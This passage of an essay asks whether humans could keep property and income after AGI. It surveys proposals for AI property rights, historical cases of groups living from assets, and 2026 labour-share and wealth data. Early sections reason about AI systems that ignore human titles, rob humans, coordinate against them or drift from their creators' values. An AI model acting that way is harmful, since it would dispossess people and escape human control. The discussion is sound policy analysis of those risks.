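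Zvi thinks large countries could solve this with capital controls if their leaders wanted to, but he doubts that leaders would answer to voters who no longer provided economic or military strength. He also points out that a heavy wealth tax is a mild violation of property rights. Redistribution therefore requires a state that is strong enough to take property from the richest owners but chooses to leave small savings alone, even though the same legal power would usually let it take those too.

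### Whether AI systems would honour human titles

A human government might protect property out of principle or habit, but AI systems that no longer took orders from humans might have neither. Among the responses to Trammell and Patel that Zvi collects, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asserting legal ownership over a superintelligence to waving a card marked in crayon at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says property has not historically survived changes this large. Kulveit mocks people who accept that their labour will lose its value but are sure their AI shares will be worth galaxies.

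Their shared argument has three steps:

- A title restrains only those who care about it or would lose by ignoring it.
- AI systems far more capable than humans might not care about human titles and would lose nothing by ignoring them.
- Human titles would therefore not reliably restrain them.

If alignment succeeds, AI systems will enforce property titles because their owners ask them to. Supporters of AI property rights focus on the case where alignment fails, and argue that AI systems that don't care about humans could still lose by robbing them.

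*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI systems. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib explains that these systems pursue their own goals, which only partly overlap with human goals, while the law treats them as a company's property. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, even though both would get 3 if they held back.

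Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then both gain from many small trades that a war would end. If trade adds 2 for each side, peace yields 5 and a surprise attack still yields 4, so neither side wants to strike first. But each would still strike if it expected the other to, because striking would then yield 1 instead of 0, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a bare right not to be harmed, of the kind some animals have, would do little. In the example, such a right would give neither side anything to gain from the other.

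Assadi says in *The case for AI property rights* that this proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour, for instance to maintain data centres. If so, the proposal could help during the transition but would fail at full automation. Assadi's own argument is meant to work even if humans do nothing except collect income from what they own.

### Fear of being next

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska, since they could amend the constitution and would win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. As evidence of the damage expropriation does, he said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% after the Bolsheviks seized nearly all land and factories. Civil war was devastating Russia at the same time, so these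 figures overstate the effect of expropriation alone.

In Assadi's view, an AI system that helped to rob humans would face the same worry. Suppose humans own 10% of all wealth, and AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to their existing wealth. Each system gains about 11%. If the precedent adds one percentage point to each system's yearly risk of losing everything, the added chance of such a loss over 20 years is about 18%, and the system's expected wealth is about 9% lower than if it had left humans alone. If humans owned half of all wealth, robbing them would double the AI systems' wealth and be well worth the risk. By this reasoning, humans would be safer after their share had shrunk.

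The calculation depends on the added risk. AI systems that could agree to rob only humans would face no added risk, so even a tiny gain would be worth taking. Zvi expects them to do this if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough by other means, and says that stronger groups have often taken the property of weaker ones while respecting their own members' property.

Filan put a version of this objection to Assadi, suggesting that AI systems could deny property rights only to those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that every AI model will eventually become obsolete while still owning what it has earned, so no model should support a rule that lets others rob the useless. Assadi added that even a model that could never become obsolete might depend on weaker ones, which could demand higher wages or stop work if they felt threatened. Filan replied that the strongest AI systems could destroy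 the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi suggested that the weaker systems could threaten to wreck those computers first, and that an efficient economy might always need small, cheap models for simple tasks.

This is a good answer if AI systems keep their separate interests and expect newer models to replace them, but a poor one if old models can upgrade themselves or if the law protects retired AI systems but not humans. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan responds that engineers can design AI systems to be easy to modify, whereas nobody designed the human brain.

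American history gives more support to Zvi. In the 1830s Andrew Jackson's government drove the Cherokees from their land despite earlier treaties. Assadi calls this irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American offers, which made later wars more costly. Yet white Americans, whose property mattered most to the economy, still had secure titles and kept trading and investing without fear of being next. Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of teaching tribes modern farming and then acquiring most of their land in partly forced sales. He estimates that tribes farming this way would have needed perhaps 10% of their land. If AI systems treated humans this way, humans would lose most of their property.

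Assadi describes the colonisation of Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything was rational for the conquerors, because the technological gap was enormous and the two sides had never shared a legal system. He therefore wants AI systems to join human institutions early, while many different systems are gaining abilities gradually. If a single system quickly overtook everyone else, nobody could threaten it and it would have no reason to respect property. He puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at only 5–10%, partly because the best models at the start of 2026 weren't ready to replace even junior software developers. That is now a weaker reason to expect a gradual transition.

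Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at very roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Filan pointed out that once one AI system breaks the rules, others have less reason to keep them. He imagined that each system might have a 0.5% chance of breaking them. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Assadi hopes the others would stop it, because they all benefit from order.

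### What AI property rights would cost humans

Giving AI systems property rights could make humans' property more secure but shrink their share of total wealth. AI systems that can legally own things can keep any wealth that flows to them, and Zvi expects them to end up with all the capital even if no one steals from humans. Assadi also expects AI systems to control most property eventually, whether or not anyone adopts his proposal. He cares more about humans keeping what they own than about how large their share is.

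For the proposal to work, companies also need a reason to build AI systems that can demand wages. Assadi argued that companies would have to train these systems to hand over their earnings willingly, and so would have a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan objected that a company able to do this could make its AI systems respect humans directly, so property rights would add little. Assadi replied that the first systems may be loyal but their successors' values could drift, and that people need a legal order that still protects them when that happens. He also suggested a compromise in which the developer owns part of an AI system's earnings, much as an investor owns part of a company.

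*How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, takes a middle course by proposing corporations that AIs would run and humans would own. Courts could fine these corporations or confiscate their assets, and corporations that profited from trade would have reason to act against rogue ones. An owner whose AI managers were doing well might let them spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

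This would keep legal ownership with humans, but it doesn't settle who enforces it. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein answer the worry about gradual disempowerment by saying that governments could tax and redistribute the corporations' assets, and that humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Garfinkel and Kulveit doubt that. Patel has a better reason for confidence about the near future. Humans currently own the computing power and the factories, and they can still do physical work that early AGI may find difficult. AI-run firms would grow faster by leasing these than by building their own in a desert. Humans are therefore in a good position to set terms early, but their advantage shrinks as AI systems build their own factories.

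### Losing property lawfully

Owners could also lose most of what they have without anyone breaking the law. Suppose that insiders own half of an AI company worth $100 billion and all of a second company, which buys the first for $60 billion. The insiders lose $20 billion on their old shares but gain $40 billion through the second company, which paid too little. Their net gain of $20 billion comes from the other shareholders, so an outsider whose shares were worth $100,000 receives $60,000. A company could also favour a few investors by paying them large salaries and fees instead of paying dividends to everyone.

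Many countries have laws to protect small shareholders from such deals, but someone has to notice the problem, prove what the company was worth and pay for the case. This is already difficult when people write the contracts, and AI systems could make it harder by creating thousands of linked companies and contracts that no human could follow. Fake reports could also make a low price look fair. Small losses each year would be particularly hard to detect. If such arrangements took 2% of a holding's value each year, the owner would have 45% less after 30 years than an owner who had escaped them.

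Owners' fear of being next does little to prevent gradual expropriation. A sudden seizure of all human property would alarm every other owner, but a series of complicated mergers might not alarm any of them. Assadi told AXRP that partial expropriation isn't necessarily irrational. He thinks that if people denied AI systems all rights and eventually fought them, people might end up with only part of what they were owed.

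An AI adviser could read every contract for a small investor, but this would help only if the adviser was loyal and about as capable as the systems on the other side. Small investors also benefit today from owning the same shares as large pension and index funds, which can afford to sue. Insiders could weaken that protection by offering the large funds better terms than everyone else.

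## Historical cases: groups that lived from assets instead of labour

Arguments about what owners would keep after AGI rest mostly on reasoning about incentives. History is a partial check on them, because large groups have lived on land, shares, oil revenue or pensions while other people did most of the work. Some of these groups stayed comfortable for generations after losing political power, but others lost their assets within a few years.

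### European landowners

In the 1870s about 7,500 families owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to The New York Review of Books. Lawrence Stone, reviewing David Cannadine's history of their decline in the London Review of Books, writes that their class also held a solid majority in the House of Commons, filled almost the whole House of Lords and governed the countryside as magistrates. Their decline suggests that owning capital and holding political office do not guarantee a ruling group's safety through an economic revolution.

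Millidge's main historical warning is the decline of landowners. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital, and factories, canals and railways needed a great deal of it, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. He attributes part of this decline to a pricing problem that owners of computing power might also face. Landlords knew what a farm could yield and charged accordingly, but they couldn't tell what a factory would earn.

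Suppose a plot of wheat yields £10 a year, the tenant needs £6 to live, and the landlord takes £4. A manufacturer then builds a mill on the same plot that earns £200 a year. Landlords compete to rent to him, so he pays only £10 a year in rent. The landlord's income has more than doubled, but his share of what the plot yields has fallen from 40% to 5%.

One reader of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Another replied that this counts only the few families who are still prominent, and that the comparison should include everyone who lived on land rents before industrialisation. That reader guessed that about 1% of eighteenth-century Europeans lived on land rents, and doubted that even 0.1% do now, which would be over 700,000 people.

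Figures for national wealth help explain how both readers could be right. Around 1700, farmland in Britain and France was worth four to five years of national income, and all wealth together was worth six to eight. Farmland is now a negligible part of the total, but housing, offices, machines and patents have replaced it, so total wealth is again close to its eighteenth-century level relative to income. A landed family could have stayed in the elite by moving its money into these other assets in time, but it would have dropped out if it had kept only its fields.

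*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) measures the wealth British hereditary peers left when they died. It uses every available grant of probate, the official record of a dead person's estate, covering about three quarters of the 4,014 peers who died in those years. Bond and Morton report in The Conversation that the average peer left over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. On average, peers stayed in the richest 1% of the population throughout.

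The timing of the peers' decline does not fit Millidge's account well. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as cheap American grain and meat reached Britain, but peers' average wealth did not fall with it, presumably because many of them had already bought other assets. Bond and Morton date the serious decline from the Second World War, and industrial fortunes shrank too. The richest 1% owned about 70% of British wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% by 1950. Elected governments probably did these families more harm than the change in the form of capital did, although some of the recorded fall must reflect money that peers moved into trusts, which probate records leave out.

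Averages for peers also overstate how well the landed class as a whole did. Most landowners were untitled squires, and Stone writes that taxes and cheap imports had ruined most of them by the 1920s. Bond and Morton found that businessmen with new titles were much wealthier than the landed families, which hid some of the decline between the wars. So Millidge's account fits the squires fairly well but the great families rather badly.

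Britain also treated its aristocrats unusually gently. Revolutionary governments in France and Russia seized noble estates. Sweden had no such revolution, but its nobles' fortunes look modest beside those of British peers. Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2019) traced Swedish fortunes in *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society*, using more than 200 noble estates for each of four years between 1750 and 1900. The Duke of Westminster is one of the owners whose fortunes survived, so his example doesn't show that owners generally keep theirs.

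Britain's landed elite lost political office slowly. Landowners made up 27 of the 49 men who sat in British cabinets between 1868 and 1886, and 49 of the 101 between 1886 and 1914. In the 1950s and 1960s up to a third of Conservative cabinet members were still aristocrats, according to City A.M.'s *Forget the Old Etonian chumocracy*, but David Cameron's first cabinet in 2010 had only one. *Estimating Peerage Effects* (Besley, Dann and colleagues, 2025) matched more than 10,000 members of parliament since 1831 to aristocratic family trees. Those with a titled parent or grandparent entered the Commons almost nine years younger than their colleagues, or six to seven years younger after accounting for where they went to school and university. They were also more likely to reach the cabinet, mostly because starting early gave them more seniority.

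Formal privileges lasted longest. The House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws in 1911, but hereditary peers kept their seats. Parliament removed most of them in 1999, and the hereditary right to sit ended on 29 April 2026. The House of Lords Library counts 85 hereditary peers who still had seats that March, and the government gave life peerages to 29 hereditary members so that they could stay or return. Millidge thinks humans' political power on Earth will similarly outlast their economic power. The British case supports him on timing, but members have little control in a chamber that can only delay most laws.

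The order of events is more worrying for owners than the size of their losses. Landed families lost control of parliament, which then raised taxes on large fortunes to levels that no landed majority would have accepted. The families stayed rich because voters chose to tax them heavily but not expropriate them.

Two features of the case would be hard to repeat after AGI. First, the newcomers were humans who wanted things that aristocrats could sell. Manufacturers bought country estates and accepted titles, and American millionaires married their daughters to British lords. AI systems might not want anything that only the old owners have. Second, landowners could learn to invest like industrialists, whereas humans might never invest as well as AI systems.

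### Shares for everyone in Czechoslovakia and Russia

The British landed class was small and began with political power. After communism, Czechoslovakia and Russia, by contrast, gave almost everyone a claim on state firms. According to *Investment Privatization*, millions of citizens in both countries paid a nominal fee for vouchers and used them to bid for shares.

Around 8.5 million Czechoslovaks took part in the first wave of voucher privatisation in 1992, when nearly 1,500 companies were on offer. Each adult paid 1,035 crowns, about a week's average pay, for a book of 1,000 bidding points. Russia issued a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to nearly every citizen, including children. Russians could sell their vouchers for cash straight away, whereas Czechoslovaks had to bid for shares themselves or hand their points to an investment fund.

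Few people could judge 1,500 companies, so most chose a fund. More than 400 funds formed, and they collected over 70% of the points in the first wave. The most famous belonged to Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with the university. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised to pay ten times the price of the voucher book after a year and a day. When the first auctions began, the managers of a few large funds already controlled the bids of millions of people.

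Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* followed Czech voucher companies from 1996 to 1999. Ownership was already quite concentrated in 1996 and became more so, and the largest shareholder was usually decisive. *Firm Ownership Structures* (Kočenda and Valachy, 2002) found that stakes grew among every type of owner except banks, and that companies with concentrated ownership tended to keep it. A nearly equal distribution of shares had therefore given way to dominant owners within about four years.

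Reformers intended some concentration of ownership. They feared that nobody would supervise the managers of a company with a hundred thousand tiny shareholders, and they hoped the funds would do it. But Kočenda found that concentration by itself did not explain changes in company performance, so it is hard to argue that small shareholders gave up control in exchange for much better firms.

The funds were often weak supervisors. *Voucher Privatization Funds* notes that they could not press for new policies without a company's financial information, and that their stakes were too small to get anything done alone. They were most successful at winning the cooperation of the managers they were supposed to watch. Czech law gave minority shareholders little protection, and several of the largest funds belonged to banks that also lent to the same companies. Insiders stripped companies of assets through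 sales at false prices so often that Czechs called the practice *tunelování*, or tunnelling. In 2010, long after Kožený had moved to the Bahamas, a Prague court convicted him in his absence of defrauding investors in his funds.

Russian insiders had an even better position. In most large firms, managers and workers could buy a 51% stake on favourable terms before outsiders could bid, and insiders ended up with about two thirds of the shares in a typical company. Workers held many of those shares, but managers controlled their jobs and could press them to sell or to vote as told. Prices also rose roughly 26-fold in 1992, so a family that could not pay for food had a good reason to sell its vouchers at once, often for less than $20 each.

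Vouchers were not the main source of the oligarchs' fortunes. In 1995 the Russian government borrowed from a few banks and put up shares in the best oil and metals companies as security. When it failed to repay, the banks sold the shares in rigged auctions, mostly to themselves. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank got 78% of the oil company Yukos for a little over $300 million. In 2003 the police arrested him, and the state then broke up Yukos to collect what it said were unpaid taxes. Most of the company went to the state oil firm Rosneft. Controlling most of the shares had protected Khodorkovsky from other shareholders, but not from a government that wanted the oil.

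The comparison with AGI has limits. Czech and Russian citizens were new to shares, and their courts were new to company law, while today's rich countries have decades of experience with both. Losing shares also mattered much less then, because Czech unemployment stayed below 5% until 1997 and a shareholder whose fund collapsed usually still had a wage. The same loss would ruin someone who lived entirely on a grant of AI shares. A ban on selling would have stopped desperate families from giving up their vouchers too cheaply, but it would not have prevented tunnelling.

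### States that live on oil

Many states keep ownership of a resource, collect the income and decide each year what to give their citizens. Norway is the optimists' favourite example. It paid its first oil money into a state investment fund in 1996, and by the end of 2024 the fund was worth about 19.7 trillion kroner, or 3.5 million kroner (roughly $310,000) for each Norwegian.

Even so, Norwegians do not live on this money. Governments are supposed to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they put at 3% a year. That comes to about 106,000 kroner per person, or 15% of average full-time pay. To pay every resident an average full-time wage, the fund would have to be nearly seven times as large. Around four in five Norwegians between 20 and 64 have jobs, and taxes on the rest of the economy still cover most public spending. L Rudolf L's comparison of a society after AGI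 with a richer and more unequal Norway therefore understates the change.

Norwegians control their sovereign wealth fund through parliament, but the fund has little control over the companies it invests in. It holds about 1.5% of all shares in the world's listed companies, so it can earn money from the whole world economy, but it can still lose shareholder votes it cares about. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk at Tesla, and the package passed with more than 75% of the vote.

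Alaska's experience shows that an annual payment can be cut even when the capital behind it is protected. The state's constitution has protected the capital of the Alaska Permanent Fund since 1976, but the yearly dividend to residents depends on ordinary law. The state paid each resident $1,000 in 1982, then used a formula to set the dividend for decades. In 1999, about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the formula did not bind the legislature. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the old formula would have paid.

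Alaska has no state income tax, so politicians had to choose between introducing one and cutting the dividend. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10% of an income of $40,000 but only 1% of an income of $400,000. An income tax would have put more of the burden on the richer family. The legislature kept both the dividend and the fund but diverted money to other uses, and the people who depended most on the dividend had the least influence over that choice.

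The Gulf monarchies look more like an economy after AGI, if citizens stand for humans and foreign workers for AI systems. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about a tenth of residents are citizens, and foreigners do almost all the private-sector work. Citizens live well on this labour. They pay no income tax, and most of those who work have government jobs.

But the foreign workers also show that being needed does not always bring leverage. The economy would stop without them, yet they can't vote, they have few or no rights to strike, and an employer or the state can send troublemakers home. Citizens have more leverage because their rulers fear unrest. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500), and Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending. Bahrain's government also handed out money, but the protests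 continued, and it crushed them with help from Saudi and Emirati forces. Its own police included many recruits from Pakistan and other countries, who had few ties to the protesters, and autonomous weapons would have even fewer.

Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. His government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. Because Kuwait shares state income through citizenship, those people could also lose state jobs and benefits, and they had no shares to provide an income instead.

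Researchers have long disputed whether oil causes this kind of rule or merely coincides with it. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those which relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East and after allowing for income. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale. He suggested that oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, which gives citizens less reason to demand a say, and that it also pays for security forces. He also suggested that because the oil industry employs so few people, a country can grow rich without many of its people moving into work where they learn to organise. He found some support for each explanation.

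Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries can't separate the effect of oil from everything else that makes Kuwait different from Denmark. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before the first oil well, and tested whether growing oil income made each one less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such effect, and in some of their results higher oil income was associated with more democracy. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, when it was already one of the world's largest oil producers.

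Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole period together hides a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and received the money themselves, and from about 1980 oil does seem to have helped autocrats stay in power. A result that appears only after a certain date deserves some suspicion, but nationalisation is a good explanation for the timing. The safest reading is that oil often helps an existing autocracy survive but rarely destroys an established democracy.

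If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on who receives the income. Governments that taxed AI companies heavily would resemble oil states after nationalisation, with plenty of money to share but less need to respond to citizens. Governments that left the profits with the companies would avoid this problem but have much less to give to citizens who could no longer earn a wage. Norway had both the money and a responsive government, which Drago and Laine would expect because its democracy was decades old when companies found oil there in 1969.

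### Pensioners

Pensioners are the largest group of people who do little paid work and still live reasonably well. Rich countries spend an average of around 8% of GDP on public pensions, and people over 65 have incomes nearly 90% as high as the population as a whole. More than half of their income comes from public transfers. Patel sees this as a model for how AI systems might support humans, so it matters why workers tolerate paying to support pensioners.

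Voting is the obvious explanation for why governments protect pensioners. About three quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over reported voting in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. British policy in the 2010s suggests that politicians notice such differences. From 2011 the government raised the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%. In 2016 it froze most working-age benefits for four years, so many families with jobs received less protection than pensioners did.

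But votes can't be the whole explanation. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies with similar incomes and populations (*Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, 2004). Germany introduced the first national old-age pension in 1889 because Bismarck wanted to draw industrial workers away from the socialists. He was making a concession to people whose labour and anger he couldn't ignore, and retired people benefited because workers expected to retire themselves.

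Past contributions also matter. In January 2026 the average retired American worker received $2,071 a month from Social Security, which people earn by paying payroll tax. Supplemental Security Income, which supports very poor people who are old or disabled, whether or not they have worked, paid a single person at most $994. Both groups can vote, so the belief that retired workers have paid for their pensions probably explains much of the gap.

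That belief has little legal force. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, had paid into Social Security for 19 years when the United States deported him in 1956 for having once been a Communist and stopped his pension. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that his contributions had not given him a property right and that Congress could change or withdraw benefits. Contributions protect pensioners because other people think it would be wrong to cheat them. After full automation, this protection would last about one lifetime, because people who had worked for decades could claim that they had earned their income, but their grandchildren would never have contributed.

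Workers also have personal reasons to pay. Many would have to support their parents themselves if the state stopped, and they expect to need the same system when they grow old. James Poterba (1997) found that American states with a larger share of elderly residents spent less on each schoolchild, and that the effect was strongest where the old and the young mostly belonged to different racial groups. People seem to be less generous to dependants who don't remind them of their own family or future.

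Of the three explanations, family ties and the expectation of growing old would be the least likely to apply after AGI. AI systems would have neither, and human owners could support their own families without supporting everyone else's. Voting power would be the most likely to apply, as long as elections still decided who governed. The burden would also be larger. Rich countries now have about three people of working age for each person over 65, but after full automation almost everyone would be a dependant. A much more productive economy could easily afford to support them, but far fewer human taxpayers would have a personal stake in maintaining the system.

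A government can also stop paying pensions while people remain legally entitled to them. Boris Yeltsin promised to clear unpaid pensions before Russia's presidential election in the summer of 1996. Later that year, after he had won, the government was short of money and millions of pensioners again went months without payment. Robert Jensen and Kaspar Richter (2004) found that affected households ate less and bought less medicine, and that the men among these pensioners became more likely to die within the next two years. The pensioners could not strike, most could no longer return to work, and they had already voted in the presidential election.

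### What the owners kept

In these cases, income was easier to keep than political control. British peers stayed in the richest 1% after they had lost control of the cabinet, and Gulf citizens live well under rulers they can't remove. But the income lasted only where someone with power over the state had a reason to let it last. Where that reason was weak, as in Russia in the 1990s, people lost their shares or their pensions within a few years, regardless of their legal rights.

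Assets alone gave people hardly any leverage. Alaskans defended their dividend with votes, Kuwaitis got their 1,000 dinars because the ruling family feared unrest, and Russian workers' shares gave them little power against managers who could fire them. Large owners had some leverage, because they could move money abroad or pay for political campaigns. Small owners needed another source of power to protect what they had, and people with only modest capital after AGI would too.

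In every case, human labour still mattered to somebody. Peers faced a state that industrial workers had forced to widen the vote, Norway taxes wages, the Gulf depends on migrants, and pensioners live on what younger people produce. After full automation, very rich owners might be safer than British peers were, because much of the pressure that broke up great fortunes in the twentieth century came from workers and soldiers whom governments needed. But pensioners would be less safe without working taxpayers who expect to need the same help. The cases provide the least evidence on whether humans as a group could keep bargaining power against AI systems, because the people who replaced these owners or took their money were also human.

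## Present-day data: who owns AI capital and who controls it

The landowners, oil states and pensioners of the past all belonged to economies that depended on human labor. The American economy still does, but in 2026 workers receive a smaller share of its income than at any time since the Second World War. A small part of the population owns most of the capital, and the people who run the leading AI companies often own only a fraction of them.

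### The labour share so far

Workers received 52.7% of the output of American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960. It stayed near 63% for much of the postwar period and began its long decline in the early 2000s. At the average pace since then, about ten points in 25 years, it would take well over another century to reach zero.

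Workers' measured share of income depends on what statisticians count. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures for employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. This share is lower than it would be if it included what self-employed people earn from their own work. On this measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of domestic income.

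The labour share can fall without machines replacing people. It equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 4.2% and output per hour by 2.4%, so labour cost per unit rose by 1.8%. If firms raised their prices by 3.5%, about as much as consumer prices rose, the labour share would have fallen by about 0.9 percentage points. Hourly pay still grew 0.7% faster than consumer prices, so the average worker got slightly richer even as the labour share fell.

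Economists have mostly attributed the latest fall in the labour share to familiar causes. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, puts the fall since before the pandemic at 1.6 percentage points and finds that it resembles the pattern around earlier recessions. The fall came entirely from changes within industries rather than shifts of activity between them. If AI were the main cause, one might expect the fall to be concentrated in industries that use it heavily, such as software and finance, but the New York researchers did not test for that.

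Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei come closer to testing it in the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026). They compare two explanations across industries. They find that technological change accounts for some of the decline, and they find less evidence that firms gained more power to raise prices. Technology here includes much more than AI. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI.

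AI could also lower the labour share before it replaces any workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out housing, factories and other investment. Data centres employ very few people for their cost, so this shift in spending reduces the demand for workers. He expects it to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment. If he is right, a further fall in the labour share over the next few years would be poor evidence that AI systems could replace workers, since a boom in building any expensive property that employs few people could have the same effect.

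The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* reports that labour's share of world GDP barely changed, from 53.0% in 2015 to 52.6% in 2025. The steepest drop came in 2023, when prices rose faster than wages, and the share has partly recovered since, particularly in Europe and North America. These figures do not yet show an effect of AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because the growth models predict a sharp change once machines no longer need workers, and the share could look normal until shortly before then.

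### What economists expect

The largest recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with good records and members of the public about growth, employment, wealth and labour's share of income in 2030 and 2050. The typical respondent in every group expected AI to advance a great deal by 2030 but the economy to grow by only about 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual official forecasts.

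Respondents also answered for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the economists expected economic growth of 3.5% a year in 2050, with 55% of adults working or looking for work, down from 62.6% in 2025. They also expected the richest tenth's share of wealth to rise from 71.2% to 80%.

In these economists' rapid scenario, more than half of adults are still in the labour force twenty years after AI has overtaken people at many tasks, so they were not describing full automation. They may think that bottlenecks, regulation and a preference for human service will keep people employed, or they may have found it hard to take the scenario seriously. We can't tell which from their answers. Trammell co-wrote the survey, but the 80% is far from his own expectation that a few patient savers would eventually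 own nearly everything.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models wages and employment up to 2030 under different assumptions about AI's abilities. A research institute that belongs to the AI developer Anthropic published the model. In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

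Workers' total income would return to its old level once the economy grew by a third, which takes about two years at 15% annual growth. But a fall of 15 points in four years would exceed the entire decline since 1960. This is a scenario, not a forecast. The typical American adult in an accompanying survey expected much milder effects, with GDP about 8% higher by 2030 because of AI and 4% fewer cognitive jobs.

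### Shares, homes and businesses

If wages do shrink, people's incomes will depend on what they already own. The poorer half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, and the richest 0.1% hold 15%. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave these central bank figures in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026).

Estimates of the richest tenth's share vary. Barr gives 59%, the economists' survey starts from 71.2%, and the Federal Reserve's tables for 2025 add up to roughly two thirds. These differences are large enough to make it misleading to compare a forecast from one source with a starting point from another. They do not affect the finding that half the population owns almost nothing.

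The kind of wealth people own matters as much as the amount. Homes are the most evenly spread of the large assets. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 figures, the poorer half of households owned a little over a tenth of household real estate by value, before subtracting mortgages, and the richest tenth owned somewhat less than half. The richest tenth also owned more than four fifths of private businesses and about 87% of company shares and mutual funds. The poorer half owned about 1% of the shares, a figure Fortune also reports.

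That 1% excludes shares in workplace pension accounts, which are more widely held and counted separately by the Federal Reserve. Even counting these accounts, 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and the Gini coefficient for ownership of listed shares was well over 0.9.

Suppose enthusiasm about AI adds $1 trillion to the value of shares that American households own directly. With about 134 million households, the poorer half would gain roughly $150 each and the richest tenth about $65,000 each. A household in the poorer half would probably not notice the gain, and might well lose more than $150 if AI made it harder to find work.

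The same figures give a rough estimate of what people would live on if wages disappeared and nothing else changed. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year. If all of it went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the poorer half of households would receive 3%, or about $13,000 each, while each household in the richest 0.1% would receive more than $30 million. The economy would have to grow almost fourfold for households in the poorer half to receive an average of $50,000. If houses earned little in an automated economy and income instead followed stock ownership, the economy would have to grow elevenfold.

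These figures overstate owners' income, since some output has to replace worn-out equipment. They also leave out taxes and benefits, and an average for the poorer half hides the households that own nothing. Still, they give a sense of scale. Growth alone could eventually make most small owners comfortable, but for a long time the state would have to supply most of their income. Today's distribution of ownership is also an unreliable guide to the future, because the firms that matter most after AGI may not exist yet, and the people who lose their jobs first may sell what they own.

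Americans are also fortunate compared with the rest of the world. Globally, the richest tenth of people own about 75% of all wealth, and fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity.

### What an index fund leaves out

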